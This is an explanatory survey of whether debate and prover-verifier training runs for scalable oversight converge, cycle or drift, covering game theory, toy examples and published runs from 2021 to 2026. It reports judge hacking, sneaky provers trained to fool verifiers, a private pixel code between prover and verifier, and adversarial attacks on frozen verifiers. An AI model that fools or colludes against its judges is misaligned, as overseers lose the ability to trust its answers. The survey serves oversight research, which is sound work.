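# Convergence, cycling and drift in published debate and prover-verifier training runs, 2021 to 2026

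## What it would mean for these training runs to converge, cycle or drift

Debate training and prover-verifier games train AI models on questions whose answers a supervisor cannot easily check. In both, one model offers an answer, an opponent attacks it or argues for a wrong one, and a weaker judge or verifier decides what to accept. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people, or weaker models that people trust, can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers hope that correct answers are easier to defend than false ones, so that training a model to win also trains it to answer correctly.

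Most debate and prover-verifier training is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earned a high reward. In these games the reward depends on an opponent that is often learning too, so the best strategy can change during training. A run converges if the players stop changing because neither can gain by changing. It cycles if they keep changing but return to earlier strategies, so that later players are no better overall. It drifts if the players' behaviour or the judge's error rate moves steadily in a direction the training objective was not meant to encourage. The drift that most concerns researchers in this area is judge hacking, where a player gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

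### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI players and a human judge. Both players see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks the player who gave the most true and useful information. One player's win is the other's loss. The players train by self-play, meaning that a model learns against copies of itself or against another model that is learning at the same time. The judge does not learn. Irving and colleagues kept it fixed in their test because training it together with the players would require knowing the truth, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. Later versions often give the players fixed roles, with a proposer who offers an answer and a critic who attacks it.

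The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported it with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose a player states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. If the total is wrong, the player's count for one half of the range must be wrong too, and the opponent says which half. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With perfect play, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Without an opponent, a judge checking a single answer can settle only problems in NP, a class that appears to be much smaller.

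Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts that the language models of 2018 were too weak for a real trial of debate, so a toy experiment used images of handwritten digits instead. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, one player argued for the true digit, the other committed in advance to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then named the right digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The players chose each pixel by a search that simulated 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, and they did not learn during the experiment. It therefore tested near-perfect play but left open whether training would ever produce it.

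Irving and colleagues knew of no theory predicting that debate training would converge, and they described how it might fail to. Both players learn to be honest and, along the way, to point out flaws. Once nobody lies, they forget how to expose a lie, and one of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. The researchers wrote that training against a pool of opponents from earlier steps sometimes prevents this, though without any guarantee. Such a pool is not always necessary, since the first version of the Go program AlphaGo used one and its successors did not.

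### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, started from the theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier. They trained neural networks to play both roles. The prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier says yes, whatever the correct answer. The two therefore cooperate when the answer is yes and compete when it is no. In a good outcome, the verifier is complete, meaning some prover can convince it of every true yes, and sound, meaning no prover can trick it into a false one.

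Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the prover-verifier game to language models and school mathematics. One model is instructed to act as either a helpful or a sneaky prover. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that do so. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and then the prover is trained against it. Training the verifier this way requires problems with known answers, which debate in its original form does not. It also means that the verifier itself can cycle, unlike a frozen judge.

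### Equilibrium, best response and the order of play

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing alone. The strategies may involve chance. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

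In some games, a leader commits to a strategy first, knowing that a follower will choose the best response to it. The resulting equilibrium is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The order can determine what kind of play is stable. A verifier that leads has to pick a rule for accepting solutions that holds up against the best attack on it, which is close to the definition of soundness. Anil and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifier-first play has the desired equilibria where prover-first play does not.

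Training only approximates any of this. In each gradient step, a learning player makes a small change in the direction that would most improve its reward against its current opponent, without accounting for how that opponent will respond. Kirchner and colleagues point out that, for neural networks, there is no formal guarantee that training will find the equilibrium efficiently.

### An example with two tricks

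A very small game shows what can go wrong. An attacker has two tricks, A and B, for getting a wrong answer past a verifier. It uses A with probability p and B otherwise. The verifier can guard against only one trick at a time, and guards against A with probability q. The attack succeeds when the verifier guards against the wrong trick, so its probability of success is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

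At equilibrium both probabilities are one half and the attack succeeds half the time. Write x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2 for each player's distance from that point. The probability of success becomes 1/2 − 2xy. The attacker can raise it by moving x at a rate of −2y, and the verifier can lower it by moving y at a rate of 2x. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment, the new values are

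x − 0.2y and y + 0.2x.

When the verifier leans towards guarding A, the attacker moves towards B. The verifier follows, and the attacker then returns to A. The pair (x, y) rotates about the equilibrium by about 11 degrees a step and completes a turn in about 32 steps. Its squared distance from the equilibrium also grows by a factor of 1.04 at every step, so the distance grows by about 2% a step and doubles in about 35 steps. The table follows a pair that starts at a distance of 0.05. Each range covers a full turn at the distance given.

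| Steps | Distance from equilibrium | Attacker's use of trick A | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 45% to 55% | 49.75% to 50.25% |
| 35 | 0.1 | 40% to 60% | 49% to 51% |
| 70 | 0.2 | 30% to 70% | 46% to 54% |
| 105 | 0.4 | 10% to 90% | 34% to 66% |

Someone watching only the success rate would see almost nothing for the first 70 steps, and in a noisy training run would probably see nothing at all. After that, swings above and below 50% become visible, but the average over all 105 steps stays within half a percentage point of 50%, even though the players have moved eight times further from equilibrium.

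Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that the outward spiral occurs generally in games of this form, where the payoff depends on the product of the two players' settings. They also showed that if the players take turns, each responding to the other's latest move, the pair stays within bounds but still never reaches the equilibrium. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, studied all games with two players and two actions, in the limit of very small steps. They proved that strategies may circle forever while average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. An average win rate can therefore match its equilibrium value even when the players are far from settling.

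Longer turns do not prevent this. If each player in the example trains to a best response before the other moves, the verifier learns to guard A, the attacker switches to B, the verifier learns to guard B, and the attacker switches back to A. The attack always succeeds at the end of the attacker's phase and always fails at the end of the verifier's. A researcher who logged the verifier's accuracy only at the end of its own phase would see a constant perfect score, even though the game never stops cycling.

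A flat self-play win rate is also hard to trust because a player in a symmetric game wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, whether it is a beginner or a champion. Debates between a proposer and a critic are not symmetric, but the same problem remains. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the win rate in their own run could be stable while both players are still changing.

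Cycling is not inevitable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, analysed games with enough curvature that each player does worse if it moves away from its best setting, whatever the opponent does. If the players start near the equilibrium and take suitably small steps, they converge whether they update simultaneously or in turns, and taking turns is much faster. In the two-trick game, a penalty that shrinks x and y by 3% a step is enough to make the spiral turn inwards. Language-model training often includes a similar penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Kirchner and colleagues use a small one. When a run with such a penalty settles, the penalty may be part of the reason, and the game might not settle without it.

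Training on past opponents can help too. Gidel and colleagues showed that, under alternating updates, the running average of the strategies approaches the equilibrium even though the current strategies keep circling. This gives some support to using an opponent pool, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they trained each new verifier on solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. However, the result is for a very simple game and does not cover networks with billions of parameters.

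### Settling on something other than honesty

A training run can converge and still be worthless, because the definition of equilibrium does not require the verifier's answers to be true. For example, the simultaneous version of Anil and colleagues' game has a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover altogether, since neither player can set up a useful exchange alone.

In the six-pixel version of the digit experiment, the liar won on about 11% of the images even with near-perfect play on both sides. The successful lies clustered on two digits, with the judge easily convinced that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only pixels that carried some ink, so an honest player could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. If that is right, more training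 would not have helped, because lying was the winning strategy on those images against that judge under those rules.

Irving and colleagues separated the question of whether training can find near-optimal play from the question of whether such play is honest. The second question matters because practical systems never reach the optimum exactly. They hoped that near-optimal play would be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". A run heading towards a misleading equilibrium will drift, becoming steadily less honest, and may then settle there. In consultancy, a baseline in which a single model argues to a frozen judge, the objective is fixed and there is no opponent to cycle with, so the likely problem is drift towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

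### What each kind of evidence can show

A reward curve records how well a player did against the opponent and judge it faced at each step. If the opponent is also learning, a rise may mean that the player improved or that the opponent got worse. If there is no opponent and the judge is frozen, a rise means that the judge approved more often, which can result from better answers or from judge hacking.

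**Judge accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the truth. If it falls while reward rises, judge hacking is a likely cause. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. For example, when 90% of the proposer's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 90%. Kenton and colleagues therefore track a correlation between verdicts and truth that is less sensitive to the mix. Anil and colleagues warn that a verifier that learns alongside the prover may score well without checking anything, by spotting a "tell", an incidental feature of the prover's messages that goes with wrong answers.

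**Ground-truth accuracy** measures how often the answers match a reference, whatever the judge decided. It is the best evidence on whether the answers improved, but it is available only where somebody already knows the correct answers, which is why mathematics is such a common test. It counts a right answer as right even if the reasoning was bad, and it does not measure the critic's honesty. Accuracy can also plateau while the players are still changing how they argue.

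A rising win rate against a fixed opponent shows a real gain against that opponent, because the opponent isn't changing, but the gain may not carry over to others. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that any game in a broad class of two-player games divides into a part where players have a true ranking and a part that works like rock-paper-scissors, where a gain against one opponent is a loss against another. A poorly chosen opponent can also hide both progress and cycling. In the two-trick game, every possible attacker wins exactly 50% of the time against a fixed verifier that guards each trick half the time.

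In **cross-play**, the researcher saves copies of the players during training, called checkpoints, and matches a player from one checkpoint with an opponent from another. If training made steady progress, later players should do better against the whole range of opponents. In a cycle, they lose again to opponents that an earlier version had learned to beat. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) separates progress against past opponents from progress against both past and future ones. The second kind is stronger, and only a table that includes both sets of opponents can show it. Kenton and colleagues made a cross-play comparison in 2026 and saw no clear cycling. Cross-play covers only strategies that the run visited and the researcher saved. A comparison between neighbouring checkpoints can also miss a slow cycle, much as someone who has seen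 rock play only paper will conclude that rock is worse, an example from Balduzzi and colleagues.

In the **fresh-attacker test**, the researcher freezes the verifier or judge and trains a new adversary against it. Suppose the verifier in the two-trick game has come to guard A 70% of the time. Success rates in self-play at that stage are between 46% and 54%, but a fresh attacker that always uses B will succeed 70% of the time. The test estimates what game theorists call exploitability, or performance against the worst possible opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues developed a general method of this kind for games too large to solve. Anil and colleagues proposed the test for verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues also count the steps to exploit, the number of training steps an adversary needs before its wrong answers convince the verifier.

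A trained attacker can prove that a weakness exists, but its failure proves little because it is not the best possible attacker. Its score is only a lower bound on exploitability, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes about a strategy board game. Kirchner and colleagues call their own attacks "far from complete". The test is still needed when a system has a long record of strong self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, and won more than 97% of games. The adversaries won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained specifically against the attack.

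**Repeated seeds.** A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Running the same design with several seeds shows whether an outcome was due to chance. If the runs settle on different outcomes, the game may have several equilibria. Researchers can also match players from one run with opponents from another, which *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* describes as a further measure of progress. This helps catch players that have adapted only to each other. But the runs normally all use the same judge, so runs that agree may all have learned to exploit the same flaw in it.

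## The first prover-verifier experiments, 2021 to 2022

In 2021, Anil and colleagues ran their experiments with small networks, not language models. In the simpler of their two tasks, the prover had two hidden layers of 100 units, the verifier had one, and training ran on a 2019 laptop. Later prover-verifier work starts from this paper because it analyses which versions of the game have good equilibria and tests whether the trained verifiers withstand attacks.

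### Rewards and the order of play

In the 2021 game the prover sends a single message, and the verifier responds with a probability that the answer is yes. The rewards take the form of losses, which each player trains to make as small as possible:

verifier's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to the correct answer)

prover's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to yes)

Either loss is zero when the probability is one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

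Anil and colleagues varied which player commits to a strategy first, by fixing its network's weights, and whether the players see the particular problem before or after committing. Only three of the eight resulting orders of play have the sound and complete protocol as an equilibrium.

| Order of play | Is a sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
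|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem (two orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing, under the proof's assumptions |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | Yes | No | Verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the problem | No | No | Prover sends nothing useful |
| Verifier sees the problem before committing (four orders) | Not necessarily | No | Verifier needs no protocol |

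The setup in the last row fails because the verifier sees the problem before choosing its weights. It can then choose weights that always give that problem's answer, so it never has to learn how to check anything.

The proof for the first row assumes that a perfect protocol exists and that the verifier can carry it out. Under any other rule, the verifier either rejects some input whose correct answer is yes, whatever the prover sends, or accepts some input whose correct answer is no, so its loss stays above zero. The verifier could bring its loss to zero by switching to the perfect rule, because the prover would respond with valid proofs, so no other rule can be an equilibrium.

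### Why a prover that commits first sends nothing useful

In the proof for the third row, the input is a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is yes if the bit is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The prover has two strategies, sending the bit itself or sending 2 every time.

If the prover commits to sending the bit, the verifier's best response is to answer yes to 1 and no to 0, which makes the verifier's loss zero. The prover's loss is also zero when the bit is 1. When the bit is 0, the verifier gives yes a probability of zero, so the prover's loss is infinite, which makes its average loss infinite too.

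Now suppose the prover commits to sending 2. The message carries no information, so the verifier's best response is to give yes a probability of one half. With logarithms to base 2, the prover's loss is 1 whatever the bit is. A prover that can foresee both responses will choose to send 2. The verifier then guesses, and neither player has a reason to change. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of releasing so much misinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

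In this example, the verifier gives "yes" an average probability of one half under both strategies, so a prover trained to maximize that average would do equally well with either. Hiding the answer gives the prover a lower loss because the logarithm penalizes certain rejection much more than even odds.

Anil and colleagues then asked whether gradient descent would find the good equilibrium in a slightly larger version of the problem, the binary erasure channel. The prover can send either the bit's true value or one of several blank tokens. Suppose it sends a blank half the time, whether the bit is 0 or 1. A verifier that has adapted to this will accept the token 1, reject the token 0 and give a blank even odds.

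If the players learn simultaneously, the prover treats those odds as fixed. It does better by sending 1 when the bit is 1 and a blank when the bit is 0. A blank then increasingly means that the bit is 0, so the verifier learns to reject blanks, and the prover ends up always sending 1 when the bit is 1. The proof that gradient descent reaches this outcome assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and a small penalty stops the verifier from becoming completely certain.

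A prover that commits first takes the verifier's reaction into account. Each time it sends 1, it makes a blank stronger evidence that the bit is 0, which puts the prover at a disadvantage when the bit is 0. It therefore sends 1 less and less often, until it sends only blanks.

The convergence proof covers only this game, which is unusually easy because a lying prover cannot send the token 1, so receiving that token proves the answer. The verifier in the two-trick game of the previous section has no such safe rule to converge to.

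### What the training runs showed

In their experiments, Anil and colleagues trained the prover and verifier with alternating gradient steps. They did not train the verifier to anticipate the prover's response, because the gradients needed for that often take a lot of computation. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could look for a Nash equilibrium and then check whether it was a good one.

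The first task was the binary erasure channel with 16 tokens. The researchers updated the verifier five times for every prover update. The training curves show the verifier's accuracy and both players' outputs. The verifier soon learned that the token 0 means no, and by about step 400 it had learned the full protocol. The researchers stopped training once the frozen verifier had perfect precision and recall. Every run that stopped this way had a perfect score, so the score cannot show whether the players' behavior would have stayed the same with more training.

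Anil and colleagues called a batch size of 2,000 and a network width of 100 "crucial". The learning rate and the five verifier updates made training more consistent. They did not report how often runs with other settings failed.

In the second task, FindThePlus, each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one plus sign, three pixels wide. The prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can examine only parts of the image, and the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, determines where it looks. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if it was blue. If the plus was red, the prover sent the location of the patch most likely to convince the verifier, but the verifier usually rejected it.

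Training on this task required more intervention. The researchers first trained the prover alone for 100 steps, to about 80% accuracy, so that its early messages would be useful to the verifier. Training it alone until it stopped improving worsened results in the later game. They also gave the prover more updates whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 steps in a row, up to 15 prover updates for each verifier update. The convergence proof instead assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so it does not explain this result.

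### Attacks on the frozen verifiers

Anil and colleagues froze their verifiers and attacked them in two ways. In one attack, the prover trained for another 500 steps against the frozen verifier. In the other, an optimiser adjusted the messages directly for up to 300 steps, so the prover's ability did not limit the attack. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer.

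| Task and attack | Recall, game-trained | "Precision", game-trained | Recall, cooperative | "Precision", cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Recall is the share of true yes cases that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted cases that are truly yes. The zeros cannot be precision, because half the cases were truly yes and even a verifier that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.5. The captions to these results also use the word "specificity", which is the share of false cases that the verifier rejects, and the numbers fit that measure. If they are specificity, the cooperative verifiers accepted every false claim under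 attack, and the game-trained verifier in FindThePlus accepted about one in a hundred.

The attacks were thorough for games of this size. They used the verifier's own gradients, and the message optimiser almost always met its stopping criterion before 300 steps. In the erasure channel, a lying prover has only 15 tokens to choose from. But one attack continued training the existing prover and the other started from that prover's messages, so both could miss a weakness far from any message the prover had already sent. Anil and colleagues accept that hard-to-find false proofs may remain.

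A more serious problem is how the researchers chose which verifier to report. They write that the verifier's performance in FindThePlus "tends to fluctuate all throughout training", and they reported the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four seeds. The 0.99 is therefore the highest score from many attempts, measured with the same attack used to select the checkpoint, and the paper does not give the other seeds' scores. The result shows that training produced a robust verifier at least once, but not that it converged on one.

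The fluctuation could be noise, cycling or a side effect of the changing number of prover updates. Anil and colleagues did not look for cycling or run a cross-play comparison that might have distinguished between these explanations. They warned that deploying such a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses two provers, Merlin and Morgana. A verifier called Arthur classifies an image from a few pixels, without knowing which prover chose them. Merlin chooses pixels that help Arthur name the right class, and Morgana chooses pixels that lead it to a wrong one. Arthur may also answer "Don't know!", which doesn't violate soundness. In trials on handwritten digits without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur developed a private code, in which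 Merlin's choice of pixels indicated the class even though the pixels themselves were uninformative. Adding Morgana stopped this.

The researchers ran most versions of the game ten times, for 12 rounds each. Results varied little between runs when Merlin could show many pixels. With very few pixels, no perfect strategy exists, and the players kept moving along a trade-off between completeness and soundness. Giving soundness more weight in Arthur's loss made training more stable. The researchers had expected a version with a separate network for each class to be more stable, but it was much less stable. They suggest that these networks, each of which had to both help and deceive Arthur, were more sensitive when Arthur switched between favouring soundness and favouring completeness. This may be a sign of cycling, but they did not test for it.

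They also saw something close to the forgetting that Irving and colleagues had predicted for debate. Once the Morgana network could not fool Arthur, it had nothing useful to learn from, and its training diverged. If Arthur later became vulnerable again, Morgana needed time to recover. Replacing the network with a separate search on each image avoided this, because the search could find a new weakness immediately.

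Wäldchen and colleagues were less concerned about convergence because their guarantees apply to any snapshot of the players, using the soundness and completeness measured for that snapshot. But the guarantees assume that Morgana is roughly as good as Merlin at finding the pixels that matter. When both were networks, Morgana's learning rate was a hundredth of Merlin's, so a high soundness score could partly reflect a weak Morgana.

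### What later researchers could expect of language models

Kirchner and colleagues wrote that the 2021 paper "showed promise in toy experimental settings". The verifier also moves first in their own language-model game. They hoped that training against deceptive provers would make a verifier harder to fool and correct solutions easier to check. They aimed for a verifier that could withstand a limited set of attacks, and did not expect perfect soundness.

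There were already reasons to doubt that the theory would carry over. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that the result for verifier-first play holds only if a perfect protocol is available. Once some error is unavoidable, a valid protocol may not be an equilibrium, and vice versa, because the losses are averages. If one input with the answer yes is common enough, a verifier may do best by accepting almost everything, including false claims. Hammond and Adam-Day also tried the one-message game on another toy task, deciding whether two small graphs have the same structure, and it brought no improvement. A good method for that task requires the verifier to ask the prover a question, which the one-message game does not allow.

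Merlin-Arthur training also struggled with larger images. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) found that the pixel version reached about 97% completeness on simple computer-generated scenes, but only 15% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 35% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Soundness stayed above 96% throughout, so Arthur was rarely fooled on the photographs, but he usually failed to classify them correctly. When the provers selected from a list of recognisable concepts instead of pixels, completeness rose to 83% on CIFAR-100 and 67% on ImageNet.

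Pretrained models already share a language, which might make a verifier less likely to ignore the prover's messages as meaningless early in training. Checking for soundness is much harder, though, because a deceptive prover can use any words, and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can resemble a right one in countless ways. Attacks on the verifier are also harder to run. Anil and colleagues could pass gradients from the verifier back through the message, but sampling text blocks those gradients, so Kirchner and colleagues had to use reinforcement learning, which provides less information to guide the search through a far larger set of misleading messages.

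## Training debaters on reading comprehension, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, two teams published results on training language models to debate, one at the AI company Anthropic and one at New York University (NYU). Both chose reading comprehension, where researchers can give debaters an advantage by hiding the text from the judge. The debaters read a short story and argue about a question on it. The judge sees the question, the possible answers and the arguments, but only the parts of the story that the debaters quote.

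The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories that take tens of minutes to read. Both teams kept only the correct answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones, and assigned one to each debater. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked any that did not match, which limited what a debater could make up.

Because the debaters were assigned sides, half of the arguments defended a wrong answer regardless of training. These projects could therefore test whether the judge found the right answer more often as the debaters got better at winning, but not whether the debaters became honest.

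### What Anthropic planned and what it ran

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) proposes an open-ended dialogue between two AI debaters and a human judge. The debaters would learn from the judge's confidence in their answers, and the judge would practise on questions with known answers. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) quotes a version of this plan in which debaters and judge train at the same time through multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several models learn in one game. The experiment reported in the update was simpler.

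| | Planned | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Open dialogue between debaters and judge | One argument per side, written without seeing the other |
| Judge | Usually a human, sometimes a model | A version of Claude 2, Anthropic's language model |
| How the judge learns | Multi-agent reinforcement learning with the debaters | Supervised training on the correct answers |
| Undecided debates | Allowed | Not allowed |
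| Frozen judge on a new task | Proposed as a later step | Not run |

Each debater wrote only one argument because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several turns.

In each training step, one Claude 2 debater wrote the arguments for both answers. The judge then produced a logit for each answer, which is a raw score that the model converts into a probability. The reward for each argument was the difference between the two logits:

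reward for A = logit of A − logit of B

reward for B = logit of B − logit of A

This difference equals the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gives A 75%, the odds are 3 to 1, so A earns about 1.1 and B loses the same amount. The scale has no upper limit, and raising the judge's confidence from 99% to 99.9% earns slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. The team first added a reward from a model of human preferences, then found that training worked about as well without it.

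The debater learned from these rewards through PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The judge also trained on some of the questions, learning to give the correct answer after reading both arguments. In the recorded talk, Bowman described the two as learning "in alternating iterations". Training the judge on known answers made this closer to a prover-verifier game than to debate with a frozen judge.

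### Which player improved

The team trained on 1,586 questions for 50 steps and tested on 500 others. They also trained a "blind" judge, which saw the question and the two answers but no arguments.

| Training step | Judge accuracy | Blind judge accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge did not improve on new questions, so the other judge's gain must have come from the arguments and not from better guessing. All three versions of that judge were scored on pooled debates by debaters of every strength, so the rise in accuracy measures how much the judge learned. The rise is also weak evidence against cycling, since a judge that had forgotten how to handle earlier debaters would have lost accuracy on their debates. The average could still hide a loss against some of them.

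The debaters also improved. The team matched them against one another and scored them with Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Bowman reported a gain of about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 64% of debates against an unoptimised debater. The optimisation included best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes several arguments and submits the one that most sways the judge. Radhakrishnan found that its benefits added to those of reinforcement learning.

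Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against debater strength, hoping to see accuracy rise, but found no strong effect and attributed this to the limits of models at the time. Bowman presented it as encouraging that the overall system got better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. Both things happened, but the judge's own training could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

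In replies to readers, the team described one instability from early experiments with a frozen judge. The debater picked up stylistic habits that the judge favored. When defending the wrong answer, for example, it always began by conceding that the other choice might seem correct at first glance. This was a small case of judge hacking, and the team said training the judge in parallel made it "a nonissue".

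This could have happened because the judge learned to weigh evidence and ignore style, or because it learned that this opening went with wrong answers. In the second case, the phrase had become a "tell" of the kind Anil and colleagues warned about. The blind judge cannot separate these explanations because it never sees the arguments. Tells should not last long in this game, though, since the debater gains by dropping any habit that reveals a wrong answer.

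Radhakrishnan did not report oscillation or a plateau. Judge accuracy rose by 1.6 points in the first 25 steps and by 3.0 points in the next 25, so it was not levelling off when the run ended. Radhakrishnan proposed a follow-up on a new task that would be close to a fresh-attacker test.

### Turning debates into preference data at NYU

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge frozen while they trained the debaters. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. Without that training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

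The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. It was generally less capable than the judge, and its only advantage was having read the story. Each debate had two turns. Both sides wrote an opening without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading the openings.

The researchers first trained the debater to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4 Turbo. They then used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To get such pairs from a debate, they let it branch:

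1. One debater, the target, writes two different openings. Its opponent writes one.
2. From each opening, the target writes two different second speeches.
3. The judge scores the four resulting debates by its confidence in the target's answer.
4. Each second speech gets the score of its own debate. Each opening gets the average score of the two debates that follow from it.

This produces three pairs of speeches, one from the first turn and two from the second. Suppose the judge's confidence is 80% and 60% in the debates that follow from one opening, and 50% and 30% in those that follow from the other. The openings then score 0.7 and 0.4. Ordinary DPO would record only that the first is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the gap, by setting a target for how strongly the debater should prefer the first speech:

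target = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.7 − 0.4))) = 0.89

Training then moves the debater towards that target. A penalty for departing from a fixed reference model determines how far it has to move. With the penalty that Arnesen and colleagues used, the debater reaches the target when the ratio of the better opening's probability to the other's is about 67 times what it was under the reference model. After that, the debater has little more to gain from that pair. If a win-rate curve levels off during this kind of training, the debater may have learned all it can from its fixed dataset.

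The researchers also tried rewards based on logits, as Anthropic had done. The debater trained this way won 42% of its debates against one trained on the judge's plain confidence.

Preference training had two stages. In the first, the supervised model debated itself on 1,252 questions, with each side as the target once, which gave 7,512 pairs. In the second, the newly trained model produced another 7,512 pairs in the same way. The researchers then trained the supervised model afresh on both sets combined. All the checkpoints they analysed come from this final run.

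The self-play was therefore limited. The data contained only two generations of opponent: the supervised model and the model after one stage of preference training. The opponents' speeches were fixed text during the final run, so the opponents could not adapt to the debater.

### How the NYU team scored the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament between the checkpoints. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The judge's average confidence in each debater across both debates decided the winner. They converted the results into Elo ratings, then used those to calculate each checkpoint's expected win rate against an average opponent in the pool.

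That win rate rose from 31% for the supervised model to 67% for the fully trained one. The fully trained debater also beat the supervised model 82.5% of the time, so it had not drifted back to parity with its starting point. Because an Elo rating gives each player a single number, it cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors relationship between checkpoints. The researchers also published a chart of head-to-head results, which can show such a relationship, but they did not discuss cycling.

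The win rate was still improving with longer training, and Arnesen and colleagues saw "indications that further optimization should yield more accurate outcomes". They did not describe a plateau or say that play had settled by the end of the second stage.

### Judge accuracy and the consultancy baseline

Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy by having each checkpoint debate a copy of itself on 433 new questions. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the supervised one (p < 10⁻⁶). Its accuracy averaged 77% across all checkpoints.

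A 4-point gain on 433 questions is about 17 questions. That is too few to produce such a small p-value from one verdict per question, so the test probably pools many debates. The p-value makes chance variation among those debates an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it does not measure how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained the debater from a different seed. They did train a separate model for one-turn debates, and judge accuracy rose with debater skill there too.

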